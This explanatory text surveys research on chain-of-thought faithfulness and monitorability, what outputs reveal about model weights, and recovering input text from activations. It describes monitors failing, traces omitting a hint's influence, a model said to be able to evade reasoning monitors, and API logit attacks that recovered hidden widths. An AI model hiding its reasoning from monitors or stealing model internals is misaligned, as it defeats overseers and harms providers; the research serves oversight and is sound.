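In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how early a model's answer becomes predictable, using DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. They cut the reasoning traces for multiple-choice questions at different points and tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways. A probe predicted it from the activations up to the cut. In forced answering, the model had to answer immediately. A monitor, which was another language model, read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or "N/A" if there was none.

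Ordinary linear probes performed near chance, probably because no single token reliably holds the answer. The successful probes learned which earlier tokens to weight more heavily.

On MMLU, where most questions require recall, the probe and forced answering predicted the answer accurately from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that take several steps, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. The researchers measured this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference near 0 means the two rose at about the same rate.

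| Model | Difference on MMLU | Difference on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The probe shows only that the answer is decodable. Forced answering is better evidence that the rest of the trace was unnecessary, because the model gives the same answer without it. On MMLU, ending the trace as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and taking the probe's answer kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens.

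Part of the gap comes from how the two methods were compared. The probe always had to choose one of four answers, while the monitor could wait until the text gave one. If the written reasoning compares the options before giving an answer, the monitor will lag behind the probe even if everything in the reasoning is true.

Two traces from DeepSeek-R1 show the difference between the roles. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence was over 90% from the start. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that fits Python 2. Its prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

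Passages in which a model backtracks or reconsiders seem to reflect real uncertainty. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, they made up 2.0% of the steps in traces where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% in other traces. This roughly twofold difference doesn't support Boppana and colleagues' claim that such passages occur almost exclusively where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. The researchers also found that these shifts don't consistently come before or after the passages that seem to express them.

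### Testing for faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how accurately a model's written reasoning describes the computation that produced its answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a given observer can detect it from the written reasoning more accurately than a baseline, so monitorability also depends on who is reading and what they are looking for.

Researchers can rarely compare a trace with the whole computation, so they usually test faithfulness through behaviour. One method is to ask a question with and without a hint, such as "a professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint influenced the answer, and a trace that doesn't mention it leaves out a cause. A trace that mentions the hint passes this test but could still be wrong about how the hint affected the answer.

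The other method is counterfactual prediction, which checks whether the trace helps somebody predict what the model will do on a related input. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had language models make the predictions, first without the trace and then with it. They calculated the normalised gain:

gain = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace) / (1 − accuracy without trace)

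If the predictors are right 60% of the time without the trace and 76% with it, the gain is 0.16/0.40, or 40%. The gain was between 30% and 38% for three models not trained for brevity. It could not have reached 100%, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. An ideal predictor that always picked each model's most common answer would have scored between 64% and 73%.

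A wrong account of the computation can still lead to correct predictions. Someone who believed Haiku's explanation about carrying would correctly predict its answers to other easy addition problems.

Tests of monitorability need a baseline because raw accuracy can mislead. If 90 of 100 traces are harmless, a monitor that labels every trace harmless is 90% accurate but detects nothing. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use a score called g-mean², which multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of other answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

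### A jury that misjudged security analyses

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa. They support this with two case studies, both mainly on DeepSeek-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model.

In the first study, the model analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. Probes could detect from its activations whether an analysis contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. But the researchers recorded the activations while the model was rereading its own analysis, and a classifier given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only the words.

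The researchers therefore took the direction that the probe used for "identifies a vulnerability" and held the activations' position along it at an average value while the model worked on 59 tasks. This changed the model's verdict on 15 tasks and removed the identifying step from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it. Doing the same with each of five random directions changed the verdict on 5 to 11 tasks.

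This result suggests the direction affects the verdict, but the evidence is weak. The software could read both verdicts in only 36 of the 59 pairs, and the p-value for the change in verdicts was 0.051, with no correction for testing more than one effect. The result also doesn't show that the direction controls this reasoning step in particular.

A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether the analyses were correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human label in 42% of the 59 test cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched it in 53%. The jury also scored below this kind of baseline on analyses by two larger models. Across all three sets of analyses, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

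In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy, and the jury accepted this. In fact, the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the copy fits.

A second human expert, who had the same materials as the jury, agreed moderately with the first, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury scored about 0.15 against either expert. The materials therefore contained enough information for a skilled reader to do better than the jury, so the jury's failure doesn't show that the traces were unfaithful.

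Li, Ma and colleagues deliberately included many cases that the monitor got wrong, so the score of 0.42 doesn't estimate how such a jury would do on ordinary cases. On the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury scored 0.66 against a baseline of 0.53, though the difference was not statistically significant. Judging a technical argument is also harder than spotting a plan to cheat. The study gives good evidence that a monitor can fail through lack of skill, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning the monitor misjudged was faithful.

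### A monitor that caught changed answers

In the second study, Li, Ma and colleagues added a sentence to 398 exam questions claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The model chose that answer 112 times, and in 48 of those cases it had been right without the hint. On one question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem, it correctly answered that the passage concerned pilgrimages, but switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when told that the professor preferred that answer.

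A monitor with access to both the trace and the answer key then correctly classified all 22 cases, half of which had changed answers. The changed answers all matched the hint and the rest were all correct, so comparing the final answers with the key would have given the same score. This is a success for monitoring the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the trace helped.

The researchers also looked for the place in the network where the hint took effect. They ran the model with and without the hint, copied activations from the run without it into the run with it, and measured how much of the original preference returned:

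R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the hinted one. If m is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after the activations are copied, then R is 3/6, so copying restored half of the lost preference for the correct answer.

Seven analyses found no compact mechanism, meaning a small set of activations that restored the preference more when the hint had changed the answer than in comparable cases where it hadn't. A scan over layers and token positions turned up some candidates, but their advantage disappeared when the researchers tested them on cases not used to find them. The hint's influence may be spread over many parts of the network, or these methods may be unable to find it.

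Of the traces the researchers examined, 73% mentioned the professor. The researchers didn't know the mechanism behind the hint's effect, so they couldn't check whether the hint worked the way the traces described. The monitor's success therefore didn't show whether the traces were faithful.

### Useful without being complete

An overseer may not need a complete account of the computation. If a bad influence appears in traces often enough, a monitor can catch many cases even though the text omits most of what the layers do. Li, Ma and colleagues accept this and object only to treating success on one task as evidence about faithfulness or about other tasks.

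Lewis-Lim and colleagues found support for this practical view when they added misleading remarks to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain wrong diagnosis. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a monitor that read only the trace scored 0.87 out of 1 at detecting whether the remark had changed the answer. But the same kind of trace can be a poor guide to what else would change a model's answer. In counterfactual prediction tests, when a related input led a model to a different answer, reading the original trace made the predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate.

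These scores apply to the specific monitors, influences and model versions tested. Further training can change them.

### Training for shorter traces

Long traces are slow and expensive, so developers train models to reason in fewer tokens. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics with three methods. ThinkPrune cuts off any response that exceeds a length limit. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises deviations from it. The group length penalty (GLP) rewards correct responses for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. L1 had three length settings and the other two methods had one each, making 15 combinations of model and setting.

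The gain in counterfactual prediction fell significantly in 11 of the 15. The three examples below show that a shorter trace doesn't always lower the gain.

| Model and method | Reduction in trace length | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Most of the loss came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a medium length target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of responses for patients in the diabetic range and in about a quarter of responses for patients with normal glucose. Its traces still described glucose as the main factor. The gain on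 this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

No trace could have helped the predictors much with answers that vary between attempts, so the measured drop in faithfulness only partly reflects a change in how well the text matches the computation. The traces themselves did get worse in cases where the related input changed the answer, lowering the predictors' accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 combinations.

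Monitorability declined less. When the planted influence was information about what the user wanted to hear, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version. On the medical questions, most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with the shortest L1 target, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62 with that target.

How far training had shortened a model's traces from their original length predicted these losses better than the traces' absolute length did. Olmo3-7B with the shortest target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test agents that work through long tasks with tools, where oversight may matter most.

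Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers trained gpt-oss-20b to be brief, then restored its monitorability with a second stage of training. After the second stage, more of the traces contained passages that affected the answer. In a version of the model that had not been trained for brevity, monitorability training also made the traces about twice as long on a test of ethical judgment, with such passages more thinly spread. The added length cancels some of the savings that developers want from shorter reasoning.

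### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, released in September, acknowledges this and says that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. OpenAI bases these conclusions mostly on tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. It concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning trace.

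The decline also appeared in tests without such instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it came mostly from shorter traces that omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. Most of the gap disappeared among longer traces of similar length. It remained in two sets of tests, one of which involved destructive actions. In the other, a patient's stated opinion shifted the model's answers to health questions, but the reasons in the traces looked independent of that opinion.

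A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol. In some tests, this was because Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often. But when the monitor had access to everything, it generally did worse on Astra.

Models may also be coming to need written steps less. The 14-billion-parameter model in Xin's study could not manage four swaps without them. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra and Sol on competition mathematics problems without written reasoning, expressing each problem's difficulty as a length of time. Astra could solve 30.9-minute problems half the time, while Sol could do the same only for 3.6-minute problems. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure, and it did not test whether Astra evades monitors. But if the increase is even partly real, Astra can do considerably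 more of its work than Sol in activations that never become text.

Architecture can have a similar effect. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

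## What do outputs reveal about the activations and weights beneath them?

Most people who use a language model see only its outputs, which are text and, from a few providers, some of the probabilities behind it. A reasoning trace is also output, so even if a model writes out every step, readers can't tell from the words which activations and weights produced them. Many different networks could have produced the same words, though each output still rules some networks out.

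### Two networks for exclusive-or

The second formula for exclusive-or, mentioned earlier, defines another small network. Call it network B:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

While network A counts ones, network B measures how far apart the inputs are.

| Input | h1 and h2 in A | h1 and h2 in B | y in A | y in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
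| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 0 | 2 |

Networks A and B give the same outputs on every binary input, but their outputs differ on (2, 0). Recording h1 on the input (1, 1) also distinguishes them, since it is 2 in A and 0 in B. Recording both hidden units on (1, 0) doesn't, because their activations are the same in both networks.

### Changes that no input can detect

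Like rescaling a hidden unit in the earlier example, some other changes to the weights leave the output the same on every possible input. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists several for networks with ReLU units. The table applies them to network A.

| Change to network A | Hidden activations on (1, 1) | Weights into y | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1 | 1, −2 | 0 |
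| Swap the two units | 1, 2 | −2, 1 | 0 |
| Triple the weights and bias of h2, divide its output weight by 3 | 2, 3 | 1, −2/3 | 0 |
| Copy h2 and halve the output weight of each copy | 2, 1, 1 | 1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Add a unit ReLU(5 × x1) with output weight 0 | 2, 1, 5 | 1, −2, 0 | 0 |

A layer's 16 units can be reordered in about 21 trillion ways, and each can be rescaled by any positive factor, without changing the outputs, so outputs alone can't determine individual weights. Swapping and rescaling barely affect an explanation, because anyone who understands network A will understand those versions once they know which unit is which. The idle unit can mislead people more, as in the earlier example of a probe that recovers x1 from an unused unit.

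### The same function with different similarities

Researchers often compare networks, or networks and brains, by checking which inputs each one represents as similar. Braun and colleagues studied whether a network's function determines these similarities. They used two-layer linear networks, which have no ReLU, so that they could derive every solution exactly:

h = W1 x

y = W2 h

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with Q W1 and W2 with W2 Q⁻¹ changes the hidden vector from h to Qh but leaves the output y unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

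Suppose the network copies two inputs to two outputs, with h equal to x. The hidden vectors for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Now let Q turn (h1, h2) into (h1 + 3 × h2, h2). The hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (3, 1), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.95. The second layer subtracts the added 3 × h2, so the network still copies its inputs.

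Braun and colleagues used this freedom to choose weights for a linear network that made its hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant, while the network still placed items correctly in a hierarchy. They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until its activations on 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants. This second case is weaker evidence because the predicted digit stayed the same for every training image but the exact outputs did not.

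An extra assumption can restore the link between function and similarity. Take a network with one hidden unit and y = w2 × w1 × x, where the two weights must multiply to 4. Adding independent noise of variance s² to both weights gives an average squared error, on the input 1, of

s² (w1² + w2²) + s⁴

The first term is 8s² when both weights are 2, and 64.25s² when they are 8 and 0.5. In larger linear networks, the solutions that best withstand noise in the weights all have the same hidden vectors, apart from rotations and reflections, so the training data determine which inputs have similar hidden vectors. Robustness to input noise doesn't have this effect, and neither does high accuracy on new data. The researchers caution against assuming that a network has task-related similarities without a specific reason to expect them.

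### A loop and a chain with identical outputs

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents two noisy networks that behave identically in a given experiment. The first is recurrent, so its units feed back into one another. Each of its four units turns on if an odd number of the other three are on, with a reliability between 78% and 85%. The second is a feed-forward chain, in which each unit after the first copies the one before it with a reliability of 69.7%.

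The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads an output two updates later. In the recurrent network, the output is the new state of unit 1. The starting state of each other unit enters the calculation twice and cancels out, while the input enters three times, which has the same effect as once. In the chain, the output is unit 3, which is right if both copies are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.697² + 0.303², or 0.578. Given the reliabilities in the recurrent network, its output has exactly the same probability of being right, whatever the other units' starting states.

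The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, and the chain has 0. Integrated information measures how much a system's power to constrain its own past and next states depends on its parts being connected, and a contested theory identifies it with consciousness. No number of trials of this kind can distinguish the two values, so such trials can't support a claim that a system is integrated.

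One internal recording is enough to tell the networks apart, because an interior unit behaves differently in each after the first update. To reach odds of 20 to 1, an experiment needs about

ln 20 / D

trials, where D is the average evidence per trial, measured as the KL divergence between the outcomes that the two networks predict. For inputs and outputs at this delay, D is 0. For one interior unit, it takes about 17 trials, which implies that D is about 0.18. Recording all four units takes about four trials.

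The two networks' outputs match after exactly two updates. They differ after one or three, so outputs alone can distinguish the networks then, much as the input (2, 0) distinguishes A from B. But He and colleagues prove that for every recurrent network of this general kind and every fixed delay, some feed-forward network has the same outputs at that delay.

Internal recordings can also fail to reveal a network's integrated information if they miss a unit. Suppose an experimenter sets all four units of the recurrent network, lets them update once and records only three. The fourth unit's reliability affects only its own new state, which isn't recorded. Networks whose integrated information ranges from 0 to 1.13 bits can then give identical data, however many trials there are. Recording after a second update helps, because by then the fourth unit's new state has influenced the others.

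When two units are unrecorded, longer recordings of the others may not be enough to tell how each one behaves. In some five-unit networks, recordings of any length depend on the two unrecorded units only through the product of their fidelities, where fidelity is 0 for a unit that ignores its inputs and 1 for a perfect one. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore give the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one of the unrecorded units directly, just once, distinguishes these cases.

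### The same accuracy with different circuits

He and colleagues built that pair to be identical, so they also tested whether ordinary training produces different mechanisms for the same task. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy.

The researchers looked for the units that carry the answer by running each network on two inputs and copying the activations of some units from one run into the other. A swap succeeded if the output then matched the answer for the input that the activations came from. They defined the circuit as the smallest set of units for which more than 90% of swaps succeeded. The circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

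The researchers did the same with attention heads in GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, which other researchers had trained identically except for the random seed. The models completed sentences in which a name appears twice, like the earlier example about Anna and Tom. The middle columns show how often swaps succeeded for the best set of each size.

| Model | Task accuracy | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Circuit size |
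|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 |

The exact circuit sizes depend on the threshold. Raising it to 95% would add a head for GPT-2 small, seed 49 and seed 343. But the large difference in success rates with two heads doesn't depend on the threshold. No pair in GPT-2 small reached 50%, while the best pair in every other model exceeded 90%.

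These models match only in accuracy. Their output probabilities differ, and somebody who compared those closely could tell the models apart. But a benchmark score doesn't reveal how many heads a model needs to produce an answer. The same was true of larger models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. All three models tested on naming the capitals of countries were at least 99.9% accurate, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models needed exactly three.

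### Finding the width from the logits

Output probabilities contain more information about a network than its accuracy does. The logits are the product of the unembedding matrix and the last hidden vector. The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the hidden vector has dimensions, so the logits can't all vary independently.

If a hidden vector has two entries, the vocabulary has four tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), then the hidden vector (a, b) gives the logits a, b, a + b and a − b.

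| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 5 |
| 2 | (0, 5) | 0, 5, 5, −5 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | 3, 4, 7, −1 |

The third row of logits is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Every further prompt would also give a combination of the first two rows. The collection's rank, which is the largest number of rows you can choose without any being a combination of the others, therefore never exceeds 2. Someone who saw only the logits could find the width of the hidden vector by collecting rows until new ones stopped raising the rank.

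In general, if the columns of H are the hidden vectors for many prompts, the matrix of logits is

Q = W H

The logit matrix's rank is at most the hidden width, and equals it if both W and H have full rank. Probabilities determine the logits only up to a constant added to all of them, so researchers subtract the average from each set of logits first. Because of rounding errors, the extra rows are never exact combinations of the others, so researchers look for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it varies along each independent direction.

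The logits don't determine W itself. Doubling the first column of W and halving the first entry of every hidden vector leaves the logits unchanged. More generally, W G and G⁻¹ H give the same logits as W and H for any invertible matrix G, because G and G⁻¹ cancel, as Q and Q⁻¹ did in the linear networks.

### Recovering part of OpenAI's models in 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues applied this argument to OpenAI models with private weights in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI's API, the interface other programs use to access its models, returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But users could also add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, which could push any token into the top five.

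For example, if adding 20 to the logit of "cat" makes its log-probability 5 higher than that of the usual top token, its original logit was 15 below that token's. The researchers repeated this for other tokens, four at a time, and recovered the full set of logits, up to a constant.

The researchers spent $1 to find that the model ada has a hidden width of 1,024, and $2 to find that babbage has a hidden width of 2,048. OpenAI confirmed both widths. For $4 and $12, the researchers also recovered the two models' final matrices, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix G. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

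Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of about 4,096. The singular values of its outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but the researchers chose 4,096 because widths are often powers of two and corrupted outputs would raise the estimate. The data therefore support an upper limit of about 4,650 better than they support 4,096.

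The method can also underestimate a model's width when the model doesn't use all of it. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per position, but Carlini and colleagues found 757, because the model's final hidden vectors effectively occupy only 757 dimensions. The researchers saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers, where nonlinear steps come between the weights and the output.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) reported in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. But withholding probabilities doesn't always protect the final layer. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered a small model's final layer, up to an invertible transformation,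 from its output tokens alone.

### Recognising a model from one output

The 2025 study uses a further constraint to identify which model produced an output. Most models rescale the last hidden vector to a nearly fixed length, apart from some learned adjustments, before applying the unembedding. All three hidden vectors in the small example have length 5, so the squares of the first two logits add to 25. In a real model, this constraint places the logits on a high-dimensional ellipse that depends on the final layer's weights.

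In tests on four open models, outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced them than to any other model's ellipse. The method even distinguished a finished model from its second-to-last training checkpoint, but it requires the final layer's weights. Working out the ellipse from outputs alone would cost over $16 million in queries for a 70-billion-parameter model, and an extrapolation suggests the calculation would take thousands of years.

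### What outputs reveal about activations

Two models that give the same probabilities for every input have the same last hidden vectors up to an invertible linear transformation, provided that the inputs and output tokens are varied enough. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves this, and *All or None* (2024) extends the result to language models under weaker conditions.

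The guarantee can fail when the probabilities are only nearly equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs models with a small KL divergence between their outputs but very different hidden vectors. KL divergence gives little weight to rare tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, this adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence, although the log-probabilities differ by about 7. Comparing logits is a stricter test, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that models with close enough logits must have similar last hidden vectors. These theorems don't cover hidden vectors in earlier layers.

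The last vectors can contain information that the text leaves out. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues tested models that answer questions about images. The few highest logits revealed image details unrelated to the question, in some cases as many as direct projections of the residual stream did. Other researchers have reconstructed prompts from output probabilities.

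Longer outputs also have structure. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that the logits for many combinations of prompts and responses form a matrix of approximately low rank in a wide range of models. They could even generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. The low rank constrains how a model's outputs relate to one another but doesn't identify the heads or neurons that produce it.

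### Claims that outputs can and can't settle

A single output can refute a claim about a network if the claim predicts a different output. For example, a network that outputs 2 for the input (2, 0) can't be network A, which gives a different output. Similarly, 1,001 linearly independent sets of logits refute the claim that a model's final hidden vector has 1,000 entries. If the logits for a fixed prompt change by more than their normal variation, this suggests that the provider has changed something. Smaller changes may not, since Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API could return several slightly different outputs for the same query.

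Outputs support other claims only under assumptions about the model's design. If a model's logits change but stay within the same low-rank space, the final layer probably hasn't changed. The provider may have altered a hidden instruction or retrained earlier layers, but this test can't distinguish between the two. Measuring a model's width from its outputs also requires assuming that nobody has disguised it. Carlini and colleagues showed that a provider could do so by adding small random components to the final layer, which made GPT-2 small appear 1,024 wide instead of 768.

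Even someone who has seen a network's output on every possible input can't tell some things about its insides, including the order and scale of its hidden units and whether it contains an idle unit. Outputs also don't directly show how many heads carry an answer, so He and colleagues had to intervene on the heads to count them.

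## What do activations reveal about the input text and the weights?

Network A has the same activations on the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0, and language models might lose information in the same way. According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), a transformer's matrix multiplications, normalisation and attention can all turn different vectors into the same one.

But a language model receives only texts made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, not arbitrary vectors, and there are finitely many texts up to a given length. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts almost surely give different activations.

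### The theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem concerns the function that takes a text to the final layer's vector at the text's last token. It says that this function is injective with probability one, under these assumptions:

- The model is a transformer in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly around any point. GELU and SiLU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU that are common in language models, qualify. ReLU doesn't, because of its sharp corner at zero.
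- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a normal distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof goes as follows.

1. Take two different texts and treat the squared distance between their last vectors as a function of the weights. This function is analytic because all the components are. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line has no area.
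2. To rule out "zero everywhere", it's enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two texts. If their last tokens differ, switch off all the layers, so that each vector is just a token's embedding. If they differ earlier, make one attention head copy information from the first difference to the last position.
3. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making these two texts collide. Since there are finitely many pairs of texts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero.
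4. A gradient descent step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it almost never flattens a region that has volume into a set that has none. Training therefore doesn't create collisions either.

In the simplest case, each text is a single token and each embedding is a single number. Two texts then produce the same activations only if their embeddings are exactly equal. Somebody could set two embeddings equal on purpose, but random initial weights won't make them equal.

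Network A shows why the assumptions matter. Its two inputs collide because their weights into each hidden unit are exactly equal. Changing the x1-to-h1 weight to 1.01 would separate them. But if all the weights and biases of h1 and h2 were negative, ReLU would output 0 for every binary input, so collisions would occur across a whole region of weights. With GELU, a collision would again require an exact coincidence.

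Real models don't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. For example, gpt-oss-20b chooses four experts for each token, which isn't an analytic step. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to Adam, a more common training method than plain gradient descent, but not to training that clips large gradients or stores the weights at low precision. Researchers therefore have to test real models rather than rely on the theorem alone.

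### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 texts, including web pages, Wikipedia articles and Python code, through six models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token vectors and found no collisions, which they defined as pairs less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. The closest pairs they inspected were mostly pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

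In a harder test, the researchers added every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten texts with the closest vectors. This gave about 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, again without a collision. No search can cover every pair of texts, because one-token texts alone form 34 billion pairs with this model's vocabulary, and longer texts form many more.

The distances usually grow with depth, but von Strauss found that the vectors also get longer. After adjusting for length, the distances stayed roughly the same across layers, so their growth does not by itself show that later layers separate texts better.

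### Recovering the text with SIPIT

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the input text from the model's weights and the activations at every token position in one layer. The activation at a position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. So once SIPIT knows the earlier tokens, it can try different tokens in the next position, run the model, and keep the one that reproduces the recorded activation.

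Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, with red = 1, green = 2 and blue = 3. Its activation at each position is the current word's number plus a tenth of the previous activation. The text "green blue red" gives the activations 2, 3.2 and 1.32.

| Known so far | Recorded activation | If next is "red" | If next is "green" | If next is "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | **2** | 3 |
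| green | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | **3.2** |
| green blue | 1.32 | **1.32** | 2.32 | 3.32 |

This takes at most nine tries, although there are 27 possible three-word texts. In general, a text of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens takes at most T × V tries, although there are V^T possible texts. The method also tolerates some noise, because the candidates in each row are at least 1 apart. A recorded activation can be off by anything less than 0.5 without changing the answer.

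In this toy model, the last activation alone identifies the text, because the digits of 1.32 list the words in reverse order. The theorem guarantees that a real model's last vector identifies the text too, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't have an efficient way to recover the text from that vector alone.

A real model's vocabulary is large enough that the order in which SIPIT tries tokens matters, so it uses gradients to choose which to try first. On GPT-2 small, it recovered all 100 test texts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. A tenth of the texts were random tokens, so SIPIT doesn't depend on the text being plausible English.

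### Gradient-based recovery on GPT-2

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) studied a slower variant on GPT-2 small. For each position, their method starts with an arbitrary vector in place of a token embedding and adjusts it until the model's last-layer activation matches the recorded one. It then looks up the nearest real tokens and tests them.

It recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates. The researchers credit the extra candidates, but the extra steps probably helped too, since a run with 2,000 steps and the original 2,000 candidates recovered about 84% exactly. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered all 100 texts and was at least 27 times as fast.

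Most errors were on common words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, which is bad for privacy. Both groups of researchers conclude that stored or transmitted activations are as sensitive as the text, at least when someone else has the model's weights.

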